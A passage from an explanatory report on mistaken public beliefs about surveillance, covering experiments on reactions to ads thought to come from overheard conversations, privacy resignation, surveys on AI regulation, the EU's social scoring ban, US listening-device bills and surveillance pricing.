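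Boerman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which efforts to improve people's knowledge had the opposite of the intended effect, indirectly reducing how much they protected their privacy. One possible reason is that the facts make some people fatalistic.

### How people react to ads they think came from a conversation

*Technically feasible, ethically questionable?* (Krause and Groeppel-Klein, 2026) reports the experiments most closely related to the eavesdropping belief. In the first of the seven experiments, 209 people imagined having lunch with a friend who recommended a medicine. In one group's version, the friend said the medicine's name near a phone, and in the other's, the friend sent it in a chat. Both groups then imagined seeing an ad for the medicine. On average, people in the spoken group put their chance of buying it at 36%, compared with 44% in the written group.

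In the second experiment, 359 people watched a video about an ad for a dating app. They rated the situation 4.20 out of 7 for creepiness when the ad followed a spoken conversation, and 3.26 when it followed a written message. The researchers call the written version retargeting, but an ad based on a private message to a friend is more intrusive than one based on a visit to a shop's website. The difference in creepiness between overheard speech and ordinary retargeting could therefore be larger than the 0.94 points measured here.

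The evidence that such ads get fewer clicks is weaker. In a lab experiment, 83 people helped to choose a fan for the room, either by speaking or by entering their choice on a tablet. Later they saw a newspaper page on the tablet, where the researchers had placed an ad for that fan. Of those who had spoken, 21% clicked on the ad, compared with 38% of those who had used the tablet. The difference was about eight people, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about one time in ten.

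The two groups in the lab also found the ad similarly creepy. Among those who had spoken, people who thought someone had been listening found it creepier than the rest did. This suggests that suspicion matters more than the ad's source, though those people may have been more suspicious to begin with.

In the online experiments that measured clicks, the effect was mostly indirect. People who found an ad creepier tended to like it less, and those who liked it less tended to click on it less. The researchers measured creepiness and liking at the same time, so they cannot tell which came first.

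People also found more accurate ads creepier. An ad for a red leather sofa bothered people who had imagined talking about one more than it bothered those who had imagined talking about a grey armchair or a white desk.

In the final experiment, 480 people imagined discussing a kitchen appliance and then seeing an ad. Some also saw an infographic saying that phones listen to conversations and choose ads based on them. Those who saw it found the ad creepier, and this indirectly reduced clicks.

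The infographic told people that their phones *had* listened, whereas a correction would tell them that their phones had not, so this result does not show that explaining ad targeting backfires. Krause and Groeppel-Klein treat this kind of listening as an existing practice, which they call "little-known yet legally permissible". They cite as evidence press reports about Cox Media Group's "Active Listening", a service that the FTC later said used no voice data. They also count audio watermarking, which relies on hidden signals much as SilverPush's beacons did, as an example.

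The experiments are still useful evidence of how people who believe their conversations are monitored might react to an ad that matches one. If Ben thinks the camping shop's ad came from his conversation with Anna, he may think worse of the shop, even if it showed the same ad to everyone in town. The experiments don't show whether he would change his mind if he were told the real explanation.

### Why people give up on privacy

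People who feel watched can also carry on as before because they have given up. Researchers call it digital resignation when people want control over their data but feel unable to get it. Privacy cynicism is the related belief that trying to protect one's privacy is pointless because it is no longer possible. People with either attitude can still care about privacy. In Krause and Groeppel-Klein's second experiment, creepiness put people off the ad about as much whether they were high or low in privacy cynicism.

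Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who completed all four interviews, 20 went through the same three stages. They first accepted that apps needed their data, then became worried and took some precautions, and finally decided that precautions were mostly useless.

One participant said in 2014 that it was reasonable for a phone to access photos and audio. By 2017 they wondered where the data behind recommendations came from, and by 2020 they were turning off important permissions. In 2023 they said, "I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all."

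Some participants became suspicious when content in one app matched what they had done in another. One described looking at fishing equipment in one app and seeing fishing rods recommended in another a minute later. Privacy controls could also raise suspicion. One person had assumed that an app did not access the microphone and photos when not in use, then found from the phone's records that it had accessed them many times. Such records help people notice real data collection, but they can also make it seem endless.

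Three participants kept taking precautions, one never showed much interest in privacy, and one had given up by the first interview. That last person had a good technical understanding of phones but thought the problem was impossible to solve: "There is too much information out there." People can therefore become resigned without holding a mistaken theory. In this study, resignation came mainly from tracking and companies' ability to draw inferences from data, both of which are real and would continue even if the eavesdropping belief were corrected.

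The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals. Being interviewed about privacy four times may also have made participants think about it more than they otherwise would. But repeated interviews show changes that a single survey would miss. Someone interviewed only in 2014 and someone interviewed only in 2023 might both say they do nothing to protect their data, but for opposite reasons.

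Resignation also makes studies of behaviour harder to interpret. Someone who browses the same way after a lesson about tracking may trust the companies, or may think nothing they do will help.

### Do people stop trusting or using AI products?

There is little evidence that beliefs about surveillance make many people abandon AI products. A survey by Frick and colleagues linked suspicion of smart devices to distrust of them, but could not show which came first. Krause and Groeppel-Klein measured reactions to ads, not whether people trusted their phones or voice assistants less afterwards.

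Interviews suggest that people who own smart speakers tend to adjust how they use them. Krause and Groeppel-Klein summarise *More than smart speakers*, a 2019 study of 17 Alexa and Google Home users in which people muted or switched off their speakers in intimate situations and limited what they used them for. Meng and colleagues' interviewees also made small changes, such as searching less or giving fewer likes, instead of leaving platforms. But Festic and colleagues cite a survey in which younger people were unwilling to change their media use because they depended on their phones.

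Studies of smart speaker owners leave out people who never bought one because they thought it would spy on them. Researchers could survey those people about their reasons, but to find out whether the belief itself reduces use, they would need to correct it in a randomly chosen half of a group and then track how much everyone used their devices.

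## Do mistaken beliefs shape demands on AI governance?

Mistaken beliefs about surveillance have influenced some laws and official inquiries, most clearly the European Union's ban on social scoring. There is much less evidence that these beliefs change what the public wants from governments. People who know more about AI tend to want slightly more regulation. Some experiments have changed people's policy views, but they used arguments and framing rather than correcting mistaken beliefs about surveillance.

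### What the claim requires

People who misunderstand what an AI system does may misjudge its risks and then ask politicians for the wrong thing. For example, someone who thinks their phone records them may support a law on microphones but take no interest in one on data brokers.

A mistaken belief may not change which laws someone supports. Ben might want the microphone law anyway because voice assistants record by accident, or he might be worried enough about privacy to support both laws. Mistaken beliefs can also reduce demand for regulation. Someone who thinks a chatbot only looks up answers in a database has little reason to ask for limits on what it infers about them.

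Researchers could test whether a mistaken belief matters by correcting it for a random half of a group and then asking everyone which laws they support, ideally again some weeks later. If the eavesdropping belief diverts attention from data brokers, the corrected half should care less about microphones and more about data brokers. If it mainly keeps people worried about privacy, they should care less about both.

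Showing that a correction changed people's views on regulation by changing their perceived risk would be harder still. The correction could also change how much they trust companies or journalists, which might affect those views too.

### Do people who know more want less regulation?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that informed people want more AI regulation than less informed people do, which suggests that ignorance is not the main reason people want it. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation averaged 5.28 on a seven-point scale, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

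The 23% of people who correctly answered all three questions in a test of AI knowledge scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than the rest. People who considered AI a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who considered it a low risk. Both differences are modest compared with the standard deviation of 1.63. The 0.26-point estimate controls for perceived risk, education and several other factors, so it can't be due to informed people finding AI more dangerous.

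The difference may not be due to knowledge. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check. People who click at random will usually fail the knowledge test, and their answers on regulation will average 4, well below the real average. Careless respondents could therefore make knowledge and support for regulation seem related. One of the three knowledge questions asked people to identify deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI, so the test partly measured whether they had heard about the dangers. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it can't show what would happen if the same people learned more.

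In the survey's main experiment, people chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. A proposal's chance of being chosen was 12 percentage points higher if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. This preference was about equally strong whether or not people had passed the knowledge test, but stronger among people who saw AI as risky. The preference for safety therefore seems more closely related to perceived risk than to knowledge. This is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly varied the proposals, not people's perceptions of risk.

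Other research suggests that the kind of knowledge people have matters. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT perceived greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Center for AI Policy's *The AI Knowledge Paradox* (2025) describes research led by Chiara Longoni, which found that people who understand AI least are the most willing to use it, because it seems magical to them. This suggests that people can welcome a technology because they overrate it.

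### Comparing the public with experts

Experts worry much less about AI than the public does, but they are nearly as likely to think that governments will regulate it too little. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports this from 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
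| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |

Demand for regulation might therefore hardly change if the public came to see AI as these experts do. Data misuse is one worry the two groups share. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the report, found that six in ten experts were extremely or very concerned about it.

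However, the experts are a poor stand-in for a perfectly informed public. They were authors and presenters at AI conferences, and someone who builds language models may know little about how advertisers use location data. Their views also seem to depend on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Differences in knowledge about AI are unlikely to explain that gap.

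*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites earlier research in which experts and the public disagreed about risks partly because of their values. Correcting mistaken beliefs therefore can't resolve every disagreement, since two people can agree on what a camera records and still disagree about whether the police should have it.

### What experiments have changed

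In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test whether political statements about AI and jobs change what people want (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Only 24% of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, but 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

Other participants first read a fictional politician's statement. A pessimistic one increased demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and a balanced one by 4.0, while an optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. These effects did not differ significantly between people who knew more about AI and people who knew less. A follow-up about two months later found no sign of the effects, but with only 2,991 participants, it could have missed small ones.

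The demand was also fairly shallow. Nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only around 3% did. The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want intervention, but not significantly more willing to sign a petition.

Greater worry does not always change people's policy views. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, 2,440 Americans read either no prediction or one saying that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read a prediction became more concerned about unemployment, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. The nearer dates did not generally cause more concern than 2060. Menon concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*.

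Framing can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment were less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies.

None of these experiments corrected a mistaken belief about surveillance. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, comes closer, because it corrects people's beliefs about the risk that automation poses to their own jobs. Researchers could do the same for the belief that phones listen to conversations, for instance by telling half the participants that the FTC said Cox's "Active Listening" service used no voice data.

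Accurate information could increase demand for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks, including the misuse of AI for surveillance. Someone who gives up the eavesdropping belief after seeing how many companies send Facebook data about them may well want stricter laws than before.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

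The popular but mistaken belief that China's government gives every citizen a single social credit score probably influenced the EU's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, its short list of banned practices included social scoring. The draft ban covered public authorities, and anyone acting for them, who used AI to judge people's "trustworthiness". Trustworthiness is also the central idea of China's 2014 plan for social credit, and the ban's focus on public authorities fits the popular belief that the state does the scoring.

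The Act does not mention China, but other EU documents from the time do. A European Parliament study of biometric technology referred to China's "social credit score system" when it discussed mass surveillance. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises on EU laws, cited the Chinese example when it called for a stronger ban. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, calls the ban "explicitly inspired by China". "Explicitly" overstates what the Act's text shows, but the influence is hard to doubt.

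In MIT Technology Review's *The AI myth Western lawmakers get wrong*, the China analyst Vincent Brussee said that with its ban on social scoring, the EU was "essentially banning thin air". He was right that China had no such score. China even joined a UN pledge with language against social scoring, which Germany and Italy had proposed with China in mind.

But an EU law applies in Europe, and Genicot points out that companies and public bodies there already score people to assess their credit, monitor their productivity at work or detect benefit fraud. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting child benefit fraud led to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

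By the time the Act became law in 2024, lawmakers had removed both "trustworthiness" and the restriction to public authorities. The final ban covers AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to either of two results:

- The person gets worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
- The person gets worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

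This rule makes sense whatever happens in China. It would be unfair for a landlord's software to reject people for returning library books late, even if no government had ever considered doing the same.

The EU's ban on social scoring covers less than its name suggests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit scoring, insurance scoring and fraud detection can remain lawful if they have a clear purpose, follow other laws and don't treat people disproportionately. The Act regulates some of these systems, including most AI credit scoring, as "high-risk" instead of banning them. Someone who has heard only that Europe banned social scoring could easily overlook the scores that already affect them.

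Examples of what the ban covers still resemble the popular picture of China's system. The Dutch law firm Holla describes a municipality that blacklists "less reliable" residents for things like failing to volunteer or separate their rubbish, and compares this to China. It might be harder to tell whether the ban would have helped in the case of a Dutch family wrongly accused of benefit fraud.

The mistaken belief therefore seems to have affected the ban's original target more than the final rule. It also left a drafting problem, because nearly everything people do around others could count as "social behaviour". Without the narrower idea of trustworthiness, regulators have to decide many cases individually.

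A defender could reply that a precautionary law doesn't need an existing example. This is a good argument, because a scoring system is easier to forbid before agencies depend on it. Banning something nobody does also has little downside, although it achieves little if nobody was going to do it. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that some critics thought the proposal targeted something that didn't exist, and others thought it was too weak. Both could be right if the law targeted an imaginary system and missed some real ones.

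### Letters and bills about listening devices

American politicians have asked companies several times about phones listening to their users. On July 9, 2018, three months after Mark Zuckerberg's congressional hearings, four leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Leaders Press Apple and Google on Third-Party Access* (2018) names Marsha Blackburn as one of the four. She wrote to Cox about "Active Listening" six years later.

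The letter to Apple, which SecureWorld (2018) quotes, referred to reports that smartphones sometimes "collect 'non-triggered' audio data" from conversations to hear a phrase such as "hey Siri". The word "collect" suggests that the phone keeps the sound or sends it somewhere, so the letter blurred the difference between waiting for a wake word and recording conversations.

EPIC's *Congress Asks Google, Apple About Smartphone Data Collection* (2018) says that the committee also asked in its letters whether phones tracked people's location when location services were off. At least in this case, worry about phones listening did not stop politicians from asking about other data.

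Apple replied in August that it did not record audio while listening for the wake word (Fortune, 2018). But the 2019 reports about Siri recordings showed that the committee was right to ask about unrequested recordings, even though part of its question rested on a misunderstanding.

Writing to a company is a good response to an uncertain belief because it takes little effort and puts the company's answer on record. A law should be based on stronger evidence, since companies have to change their products to comply.

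California and Illinois considered laws on device microphones and voice recordings in 2019. California already required companies to tell people setting up a smart TV about its voice recognition. AB 1395 would have extended the state's rules to smart speakers and limited the use of recordings for advertising without the user's consent. Illinois's Keep Internet Devices Safe Act would have stopped companies from turning on a device's microphone without first giving its owner certain information. The Illinois bill passed the state senate, but neither bill became law.

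Both bills would have had a purpose even if no phone eavesdropped to target ads, because of software like SilverPush's and accidental recordings by voice assistants. The Illinois bill's main weakness was that it relied on notices, and many people accept terms without reading them. California's limits on what companies could do with a recording would have protected people better.

There is little sign that these bills kept legislators from dealing with data brokers. In 2019, the year the smart speaker bill stalled, California passed a law requiring brokers to register with the state. In 2023 it passed the Delete Act, which lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request.

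In the Active Listening case, the FTC punished companies for false claims about voice data but left them free to sell brokers' email lists, so the case looks more like a distraction. But the FTC brought it over deception, so it was not a good opportunity to write new rules for brokers.

Businesses can be mistaken about surveillance too, as some of Cox's customers presumably were. If enough companies believe that listening is possible and profitable, someone may try to build a tool for it. A ban on eavesdropping for ads could therefore be a worthwhile precaution, even though audits have not found any app doing it.

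### Surveillance pricing

Surveillance pricing means using personal data to set prices. A camping shop does this if it charges a customer more for a tent because her browsing suggests she is in a hurry, but not if it raises the price for everyone before a holiday weekend.

In July 2024 the FTC began studying companies that help retailers set prices. Its staff published initial findings on January 17, 2025. According to MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025), the FTC said that details such as location and browsing history "can be frequently used" to show people different prices. The data could also include mouse movements and products left in an online basket.

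The FTC's findings were mainly about what companies could do. The agency said the companies had a wide range of data for tools that "can influence" the price someone sees, and that ad-targeting techniques could potentially be used to target prices too. The law firm BCLP noted in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff's research summaries discussed only hypothetical uses.

Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing the findings so early. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, said the Democratic majority had rushed out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents so that it could issue a press release before President Trump took office. Ferguson was a political opponent of that majority, but the summaries are labeled as initial findings. They are good evidence that the tools exist, but not of how often shops use them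 to charge individuals more.

According to MLex's headline, personal data is "used" to set prices, but in the finding below it, the data "can be" used that way. People similarly infer what happens from what is possible when they conclude that phones eavesdrop because they have microphones. The inference is more reasonable for prices, because companies sell tools for setting prices with personal data and shops have an obvious reason to want them.

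People have also made the opposite mistake. A 2005 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 64% of American internet users did not know that an online shop could legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day, though more people may know this now. Someone who wrongly thinks the practice is illegal has no reason to ask for a law against it.

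Tests of retailers have found different prices for different shoppers, but have rarely shown that personal data was the reason. In a 2014 study, *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak and colleagues compared what real users and invented accounts saw on 16 shopping and travel websites. They found evidence on nine sites that some people saw different prices or a different order of products. Showing someone the expensive hotels first can make them spend more, even if each hotel's price is the same for everyone.

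In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, published a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart. More than 400 volunteers looked up the same products at the same time, and some saw prices up to 23% higher than others for an identical item from the same shop. Instacart said it had assigned the prices at random and had not used personal data. It ended its price tests later that month.

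Someone who saw a higher price than a neighbour did might easily conclude that Instacart knew how much they could afford. If Instacart's account is true, they would be wrong about the reason but right that they were charged more, and they might object just as strongly to the real reason.

New York passed the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act in May 2025. When a shop uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price, the law generally requires it to display this notice: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on free speech grounds, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October, and the law took effect in November. Colorado legislators considered but did not pass a broader bill in 2025 that would have banned some uses of surveillance data to set prices and wages.

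New York's law is easier to justify on weak evidence than a ban would be. Only shops that use personal data to set prices have to display a notice, so the notices will also show whether the practice is common. But the law doesn't cover every pricing practice that people might find unfair. If Instacart really chose its prices at random, for example, it would not have had to display a notice.

Customers also can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people. Anna could see the notice next to a discount and assume the shop was overcharging her.

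A rule on surveillance pricing, unlike a law about microphones, concerns the same personal data that makes data brokers a problem. The FTC found that pricing companies had data from third parties as well as from shops and their customers. But New York's notice doesn't identify the data the shop used or who supplied it, so Anna would not learn from it which broker to ask to delete her data.
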